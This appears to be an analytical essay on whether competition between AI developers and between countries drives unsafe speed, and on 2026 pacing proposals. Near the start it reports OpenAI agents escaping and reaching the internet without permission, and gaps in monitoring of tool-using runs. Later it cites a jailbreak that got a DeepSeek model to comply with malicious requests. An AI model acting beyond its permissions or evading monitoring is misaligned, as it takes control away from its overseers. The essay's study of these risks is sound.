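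In September, another agent reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). About four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The two pauses total about six weeks, or 1.6 index points if nothing else had moved forward in that time.

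OpenAI may have paused for reasons other than safety. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have frightened investors. It had also just lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition may have helped to cause the pause, since researchers who are unhappy with one company's safety work can threaten to join another, while a monopolist's researchers could only threaten to leave the field.

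The pauses also came after the damage. Before July, OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to every test and training run in which models could use tools. It had focused the monitoring on training its most advanced models and using them inside the company, which it considered the riskiest work. It may have left the rest uncovered to keep up with its rivals, or it may have been unwilling to use so much computing power on a danger it considered remote, a mistake that a developer without rivals could easily make.

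In a post quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. If slowdowns become common without such an agreement, that would be good evidence that competition is weaker than the petition claimed.

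The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and accepted a lower score on a hacking test as a result.

A developer that cared only about beating its rivals on every test would have kept the higher score. But most customers don't buy a model for its ability to attack computers, so the decision probably cost Moonshot little business.

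Moonshot also had a stronger reason than most developers to remove the material, because it lets people download its models. Once they have a copy, Moonshot can't withdraw it or monitor what they do with it, so it has to build in any protection before release. This would be true even if Moonshot had no competitors. Its decision suggests that developers can take some safety measures in a race, especially ones that remove abilities few customers want. It is much weaker evidence about measures that would delay a release or make a model worse at writing software.

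### Whose explanation to believe

AI companies have good reasons to blame their rivals when they weaken a safety promise. It makes the change look like a response to somebody else's behaviour, and it supports demands for rules that would bind everyone.

A company's claim that competition led it to weaken safety work is weak evidence if companies would often blame competition anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that companies blame competition 90 percent of the time when it is the cause and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. Someone who initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should be only 60 percent confident that competition was the cause after hearing a company blame it.

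A company's admissions are more convincing when they weaken its own case. Anthropic had no obvious reason to volunteer that the situation it feared hadn't arisen, and OpenAI gained little by revealing gaps in its monitoring. The anonymous testers at OpenAI are useful witnesses because they experienced the shorter deadlines directly, like the NASA workers who felt schedule pressure that every manager denied. But the testers may not have known why executives set those deadlines.

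The record is also incomplete. After the July incident, OpenAI disclosed dozens of other cases in which its agents had acted without permission. According to Kahn, the research company Transluce reported signs in September of another possible case that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. A company that delays a model for safety reasons might also keep quiet about it to avoid worrying investors, so nobody can tell from the published cases how often developers cut safety work or protect it.

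Better evidence would come from individual decisions to cut safety work. If a company planned eight weeks of testing and cut it to two on the day a competitor announced a similar model, rivalry would very likely be a cause. If it made the same cut when a new training method arrived, with no competitor close to a release, opportunity would be the more likely cause. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Evaluators with that much access could see when a testing plan changed and perhaps learn what worried the managers who changed it.

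## Can racing help if a safety-focused developer leads?

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought AI might be extremely dangerous, and the company then built some of the most capable AI in the world. Its explanation for doing so is the best-known version of the view that racing can make AI safer. The company argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful developer builds it. It also argues that a careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, set standards that rivals and lawmakers copy, and, if it gets ahead, use its lead to work on safety.

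### Coming anyway

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases its forecast on scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow. AI's progress since then has supported the forecast.

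But even if AI is coming anyway, one more developer could make it come sooner. Members of Anthropic's founding team thought rapid progress was likely, and they had done a lot to bring it about. They worked out scaling laws for AI in 2019 and led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

Anthropic tried to limit its effect on the pace of AI progress. It generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Anthropic gave up some of its lead for safety, but it did so for less than a year and stopped as rivals caught up.

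A safety-focused developer that joins the frontier also adds a rival to the race. In Gan's model, going from two racing developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 percent to 75. The newcomer could offset this by producing safety research that everyone uses. If all three developers learned about safety 1.5 times as fast, the risk would be 59 percent, and at twice as fast it would be 44 percent. The newcomer would therefore have to speed up everyone's learning by between 50 and 100 percent to cancel out the effect of its own arrival.

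One company would find that hard to achieve, but it might succeed if it invents methods that every developer adopts. The requirement would be lower if real companies responded less strongly to a new rival than Gan's do.

### Studying the most capable models

Anthropic gives several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to know whether a method keeps working as models grow. If advanced AI is uncontrollable, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models could show this convincingly. Paying to use another company's model isn't enough, because researchers also need to retrain models and examine their internal workings.

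The experiments with AI safety researchers give this argument some support, since some methods that worked on small models did not work on larger ones.

However, these are reasons to be near the frontier, not to lead it. In 2023, Anthropic worried that careful researchers would have to work with systems "far behind the frontier". A developer that stayed three months behind could study nearly everything the leader could, while putting less pressure on the leader to hurry. It would lose some revenue and influence, and it would discover new dangers later.

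Racing also leaves less time to learn from each model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI would then be replaced twice as quickly, so researchers would have half as long to use it for safety work. They would therefore know less at each level of capability than if development had been slower.

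Much safety research, such as tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden objectives, is useful mainly because it helps developers decide when to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such work loses much of its value if competition prevents a developer from acting on the results. This is a serious problem for a company that races in order to do safety research. Its warnings could still persuade governments to act, but Anthropic has found its own test results too ambiguous to make a strong case to others.

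### The race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic aims to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. If one developer shows that a safeguard is affordable, its rivals have less excuse for leaving it out, and lawmakers have a working example to copy.

Good evidence suggests that something like this happened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have now done so, and notes that many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Some companies have also built filters, similar to Anthropic's, against requests for help with biological weapons.

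Anthropic probably can't take all the credit for other companies' safety frameworks. Governments were also pressing for them, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Still, it is harder for a company to dismiss a policy as impractical when it already works at a competitor.

Rivals have so far mostly copied safety measures, such as frameworks and filters, that slow a developer down much less than a six-month pause would. Gan's figures suggest how much a race to the top could achieve if it changed safety effort but not the reasons for speed. Suppose all three developers raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 percent to 25. They would also raise the share for capability research from 50 percent to 75, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 54. That reduction would only roughly offset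 the risk added by the third developer. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

Companies can copy weaker standards as well. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI published its own clause about adjusting its requirements in response to rivals. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was following Anthropic's example. GovAI's researchers worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

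On the other hand, they welcome a newer promise from Anthropic. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. This helps safety even when Anthropic isn't the leader.

By September 2026, Amodei thought investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow down. He still calls this a race to the top but no longer relies on rivals to follow voluntarily.

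### A lead as a time budget

Suppose a developer has 12 months of work left before its AI reaches a critical level of capability, and its only rival has 18. If both work at the same pace, the leader can pause for six months and still reach that level no later than the rival.

At Gan's rate of learning, six months of ordinary safety research would cut the later hazard by about 40 percent. A developer with a six-month lead that wanted to stay a month ahead could use only five of those months, which would cut the hazard by about 35 percent. If it also moved its computing power from capability research to safety during those five months, it would learn about 2.16 times as fast and cut the hazard by about 61 percent. Even a modest lead could therefore be valuable if the leader used it for safety research.

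But the rival may speed up by learning from the leader's published work, hiring its staff, or training on its models' answers (distillation). The table shows how the rival's speed changes the leader's budget.

| Rival's speed compared with the leader's | Months until the rival arrives | Longest pause the leader can afford | Cut in later hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% slower | 24 | 12 months | 64% |
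| Same | 18 | 6 months | 40% |
| 25% faster | 14.4 | 2.4 months | 19% |
| 50% faster | 12 | None | 0% |

If a rival is 25 percent faster, the leader loses more than half of the time it could pause without falling behind, because the rival gains ground both during the pause and after it. A leader that planned a six-month pause and noticed the rival's speed too late would finish 3.6 months after the rival.

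A safety-focused developer could lose its lead immediately if its model were stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only level 5 would protect a model against a determined attack by a well-resourced state. The leader may therefore have to use part of its lead time to improve security so that it can keep the rest.

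The percentages in the table also leave out the danger from the leader's current models during the pause, and all the danger from the rival's models. If the rival ignores the leader's safety research, its AI will be no safer. The leader can then protect the world only if it can use its own AI to prevent a later catastrophe, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses that the rival's AI could exploit. If it can't, a careful leader may only delay the danger by a few months.

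The leader also has a commercial reason to keep its lead. In Gan's contest, a developer six months ahead of a single rival has a 61 percent chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. If it spends the whole lead on safety, its chance falls to 50 percent. So a lead doesn't remove competitive pressure, because the developer has to give up some of its commercial advantage to use the lead for safety.

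Real leads between companies may be much shorter than six months. When developers are as close as Google and OpenAI were in autumn 2026, the leader has almost no extra time for safety work.

### When one developer holds back

A developer without a lead could also slow down and accept falling behind. Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing developers does this and the other two respond in their own interest. If none of the three slows down, the research share is 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent, as before.

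| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the full benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One developer's restraint reduces the risk by less than a third as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own models becoming less dangerous. If the rivals in the top row had kept their research at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

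The restrained developer gives up a lot for this. By Gan's formulas, it would finish the takeoff period after 69 months, about four years behind its rivals, and have about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

If the prize were worth less than Gan assumes, the developer's rivals would instead speed up slightly in response to a small amount of restraint.

These results support Anthropic's claim that a developer holding back alone would lose its position, but not its second claim, that the world could become less safe, since the risk falls in every row. However, that second claim depends on some developers being more careful than others, and Gan's developers are all equally careful.

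### Leading China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the idea of a lead to countries. It argues that democracies must stay ahead of China because the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and military power. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It thought the right policies could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028, giving democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI.

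Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But developers can change. Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies Anthropic criticises, later removed material about cyberattacks from its training data.

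Anthropic accepts that close competition is dangerous. It warns that if Chinese developers are level with American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. It mainly proposes slowing China down by stopping chip smuggling, blocking access to American chips in foreign data centres and preventing distillation. In the earlier example, a rival that was 25 percent slower doubled the leader's time budget to 12 months without the leader speeding up.

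But a country's lead doesn't automatically give its companies time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing, and without a common rule on speed, they could keep racing instead of using a 12-month lead over China. Anthropic's article proposes ways to get the lead but no plan for using it to slow development at home.

American politicians often worry that safety rules would make the country lose the race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the writer Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the rules proposed in 2025, which would mostly make large developers publish safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they found. He guesses that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training a single new model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including delays and extra staff, would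 be closer to 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

Alexander puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. If safety rules added 2 percent to costs, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one, which on his figures would shorten the lead by three to six days. By comparison, he cites an estimate that allowing China to buy advanced American chips could shrink America's advantage in new computing power to about two to one. Safety rules might even help America keep its lead by making companies protect their models from spies.

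Alexander's estimate is rough, but even if the rules cost ten times as much, the United States would lose only a month or two. This is a good reply to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China. It doesn't show that the United States could slow development by a year and stay ahead, and Alexander doesn't claim it does.

A long national lead might also be dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the argument that America must build superintelligence first because it would provide a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China knows it, they argue, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety. Better security could stop China from catching up by stealing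 American research, but it could also make an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman add that an American victory wouldn't necessarily protect democracy. A system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give the few people controlling it enormous power at home.

Their argument is strongest against people who expect one country to gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic's article describes a contest with no finish line, which gives China less reason to risk a war. But it also describes an American lead that keeps growing, which may not reassure Chinese leaders.

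### Would the rival race anyway?

People who favour racing often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, shows that whether this description fits depends on how dangerous the technology is. In its model, a side that builds a controllable superintelligence gains as much as the other side loses. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer a disaster. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes.

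Suppose winning is a gain of 1, the disaster is a loss of 9, and both sides are equally likely to finish first if both build. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, a side gains by building even if its rival has stopped, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building alone is worse than not building, and each side would stop if it were sure that the other would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The game changes from one to the other when the chance of losing control equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from the disaster,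 which is 10 percent with these numbers.

The harm of losing to the rival affects what a side should do if the rival builds, but not whether it should build when the rival has stopped.

The 10 percent threshold holds only if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that winning might be at least as good as the disaster would be bad, because the winner could shape the whole future. If the benefit and the harm were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent. Leaders who hope AI will greatly extend their own lives might also accept more risk.

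Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China. They give an example of how mistrust could still lead to a race. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They would build it, but if an agreement with reliable inspections cut the 20 percent to 5, they would hold back.

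Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race by convincing them that they are in danger of being dominated. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that races alone gets 4, two countries that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance.

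They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing works as well for a country as holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. They therefore need another reason for a country to hold back, such as the extra benefits of cooperation, which they also argue for. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

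Whether China is racing therefore matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China still doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race justified by Chinese competition could cause China to start racing.

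This argument is less convincing when applied to companies. Frontier developers already compete for customers, staff and investors, and a careful developer can't prevent that competition by staying out.

### If the careful developer withdraws

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if careful developers held back, the least careful ones would set the pace. Whether the world is safer with careful developers in the race depends on how much more careful they are and how much they speed everyone else up.

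Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 10 percent chance, and only the first to finish can cause one. If the careful developer joins and each is equally likely to win, the average risk is 25 percent. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if the race itself adds less than 15 percentage points. If the careful developer has only a one in four chance of winning, the average is 32.5 percent, and the race must add less than 7.5 points.

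Racing could also make the careful developer more like its rival. If competition led it to cut testing until its own risk was 30 percent, and it won half the time, the average risk would be 35 percent, even if the careless developer became no worse. Joining the race would then help only if it raised the risk by less than 5 percentage points in other ways.

Outsiders would also have to know which developer is the careful one. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they didn't trust Google to control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over similar worries. Each company hoped to be more responsible than the last, but became another competitor at the frontier. OpenAI's pause in 2026 doesn't settle which developer is more careful. Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and outsiders couldn't tell from that statement whether it was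 right or overconfident.

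## Does the cause of speed change what would reduce the risk?

One careful developer can do only so much to reduce the risk, whether it joins the race or stays out, so most proposals would apply to every frontier developer. Which proposals would work depends on why developers are moving fast.

If developers hurry because they fear each other, each would like to slow down as long as the others do too, so they have a reason to make an agreement and help enforce it. If they hurry because the next advance is worth having, an agreement among themselves changes little, and so does a merger that leaves only one developer. In that case, someone outside the industry has to set a limit that applies even to a developer with no rivals.

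Real developers are probably driven by both opportunity and racing. In Gan's model, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent, but only to 33 percent if developers lose 2.75 percent of their expected gains for each month of delay. In the second case, agreement would remove more than half the danger, but to reach 6 percent, a government would have to impose another 32 months of delay on companies that didn't want it.

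### When rivals can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, shows when two competing firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum that Fudenberg and Koh call racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never restart.

The model includes a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that people know how to handle. The threshold rises at a constant rate, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. The model assumes no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. Pacing means that the firms advance together along the threshold.

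Suppose a month of racing raises a firm's own profits by 4 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of racing speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it. A firm that races instead of pacing then gains an extra half-month of progress every month. This adds 2 percent a month to its profits if it races alone, but only 1 percent if both firms race, because each firm's extra progress lowers the other's profits by 1 percent.

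| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do, starting level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 1% a month | Race |
| Between 1% and 2% a month | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 2% a month | Pace |

When the hazard is below 1 percent, both firms are better off racing, so they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement. In this case, opportunity drives the speed, and only an outside limit would reduce the risk.

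Between 1 and 2 percent, both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains little by slowing down, since it gives up its lead and is safe only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a firm with a small lead that slows down against such a rival ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. Agreements and trust matter most in this range because they can move the firms from the equilibrium where both race to the one where both pace.

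Above 2 percent, even a short period of safety is worth more to a firm than its lead, so the firm slows down even if its rival never does.

Removing one of the firms could increase the risk. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a firm with no rival, but suppose progress is worth as much to that firm as to one with a rival. Their profit formula then implies that it would gain the full 2 percent a month from racing, because no rival would take half of it back. It would therefore race at a hazard of 1.5 percent a month, where two rivals might have paced. Removing a firm could instead reduce the risk in a market where firms gain mainly by taking each other's customers.

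Firms can hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race if the other speeds up. If one firm is ahead when they start, it waits while the other catches up. This works only if the leader isn't too far above the threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long, and is so dangerous in the meantime, that the leader prefers to keep racing. Firms that put off slowing down can therefore lose the chance.

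Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. At the pace that is best for all three developers in Gan's model, a developer that secretly saved a month would gain 2.75 percent and add less than 0.1 percent to the cumulative hazard. It would therefore cheat. But developers in Gan's model choose their research share once and can't react to cheating later, as developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. So whether real companies could hold each other to a promise depends on how soon they would notice a breach.

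### Hidden progress

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a rival sees each advance only after a fixed delay, when the firm releases its model. Profits and danger also come from the release. A firm can race in secret during the delay and keep the resulting lead even after its rival starts racing too.

Suppose the firms in the illustration discount the future at 3 percent a month. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if the hazard is 1.1 percent a month, the firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about 5 months. If the hazard is 1.5 percent, they can tolerate a delay of about 31 months, because cheating is more likely to end in a disaster that the cheat also suffers. They would pace regardless of secrecy if the hazard were above 2 percent, but below 1 percent they wouldn't pace however open they were.

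Outside evaluators can shorten the delay by reporting what unreleased models can do. They are most useful when the danger is barely large enough for firms to want to slow down.

The model is greatly simplified. It has only two firms, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do, and the firms ignore society's losses. Faster safety research would make pacing easier because firms would gain less by moving faster than the safety threshold. If the threshold rose at three quarters of racing speed, the two cut-offs in the illustration would fall from 1 and 2 percent to 0.5 and 1 percent.

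The most doubtful assumption, as in Gan's model, is that the firms know the hazard. If the true hazard is 1.5 percent a month but executives believe it is 0.5 percent, they will race and see no reason to negotiate. Convincing evidence of danger could then slow them more than any inspection system.

### Publishing every finding

Gan considers a more radical way to end the race, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All three developers then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. A developer's research also moves all three forward, and the developer's share of the resulting danger matches its share of the time saved, so the hazard externality disappears too.

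Developers would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication removes rivalry but not opportunity, so if each month of delay reduced developers' expected gains by 2.75 percent, they would still run a 33 percent risk.

No real release would fully match Gan's version, either. A company that published a few months late would have a head start for those months, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it also omits the danger of somebody using the findings to build a weapon. A partial release might therefore spread dangerous knowledge without ending the race.

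Publishing safety research can protect everyone without giving away a developer's lead. Unlike publishing research, letting outsiders monitor how much computing power a developer spends on safety makes no findings public.

### What the 2026 proposals would change

Between July and December 2026, AI companies, their employees and the US government proposed several plans that address different parts of the problem.

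| Proposal | What it mainly acts on | Would it slow a developer with no rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement (July) | Rivalry, by preparing tools for a joint slowdown | Only if a government used the tools on it |
| Amodei's evaluators inside companies (September) | Safety effort, and rivalry if competitors learn the findings | No |
| Amodei's coordination, first among democracies and then globally (September) | Rivalry and pace | Only if governments made the limits law |
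| White House Accord (September) | Safety effort | No |
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits (November) | Pace | Yes, if somebody enforced them |

"Pacing the Frontier" blames competition between companies and between countries for the speed of AI progress. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta. Soon after publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

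One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, also pointed to opportunity. He wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". An agreement between companies wouldn't make those improvements harder to find.

Nate Soares thinks the statement plays down the danger. He doubts that the "security measures" it mentions could contain a superintelligent AI, in which case extra time to develop them would be of little use. Mowshowitz replies that vague wording was necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Both can be right, since a statement that prepares for a slowdown is useful even to people who want a much longer slowdown.

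Amodei's first step is for every company to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. This step doesn't limit speed, but Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's results support him if competitors can learn enough from the evaluators to detect cheating.

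Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third is for governments to seek similar terms with authoritarian states. Both steps would limit the pace of progress directly, though he says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Companies that agree to slow down could break competition law, so Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. Gan notes that US guidance already calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. He suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

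Coordination among democracies would also leave other states free to continue. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* therefore proposes giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy that would work alongside the United Nations. This would address rivalry between countries better than Amodei's second step, but it would be harder to achieve, and American companies could start slowing down sooner if they didn't wait for it.

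### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to make sure they work, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies develop AI.

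Gan finds that such audits would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain just as much from speeding up. The audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort. If all three developers doubled the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent, while also raising the share for capability research from 50 to 59 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. It would fall further if they kept the capability share at 50 percent.

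Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let companies choose their own speed. However, Gan doesn't model an auditor who can block a training run or a release. If companies had to wait after a bad audit, audits would limit their pace and give them a reason to do safety work early to avoid delays.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on the limits.

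This plan would apply regardless of why a developer was moving fast. A monopolist expecting enormous profits from its next model would have to wait at the threshold like any other developer.

Companies under a limit on capability could still race to each threshold, however. The first to satisfy the safety requirement could then move ahead of the others, so companies would compete to produce evidence of safety soonest. That could be very good for safety if the evidence were hard to fake. If companies judged their own evidence, those with the lowest standards would have the advantage.

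An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would address part of this problem by having all developers pause related work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company would then lose less by reporting a bad result, because its rivals couldn't use the delay to overtake it.

Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh, since requiring safeguards first would be a real constraint. But if the companies set the limits themselves, they can keep moving any limit that becomes inconvenient.

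### Choosing a yardstick

Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

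Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Such openness makes it easier to keep pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it could encourage a company that discovers a close rival to cut corners on safety. Openness seems safest when companies already have a limit to keep to.

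In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) reported Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

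Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would not prevent. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Scores on Epoch AI's index at fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among downloadable reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, freezing perplexity would slow progress from 14 points a year to about 7.

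That is an optimistic estimate of the limit's effect, because companies that couldn't lower perplexity would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov acknowledges that it might not apply to the leading companies. Still, halving the pace would give safety researchers and lawmakers twice as long at each level of capability, so perplexity could be useful as one of several measures.

### Who benefits from a slowdown?

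Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals for ending the race benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning and which is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's employees for similar work would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

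Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he had already called for frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This is a good answer to the charge that he opposes binding rules, but it doesn't address Karpf's worry about independence. Even if the law requires an evaluator, a company that chooses and pays its own has a lot of influence over it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how access can be limited when the company controls it. Evaluators would be more credible if a public body appointed them and companies couldn't dismiss them.

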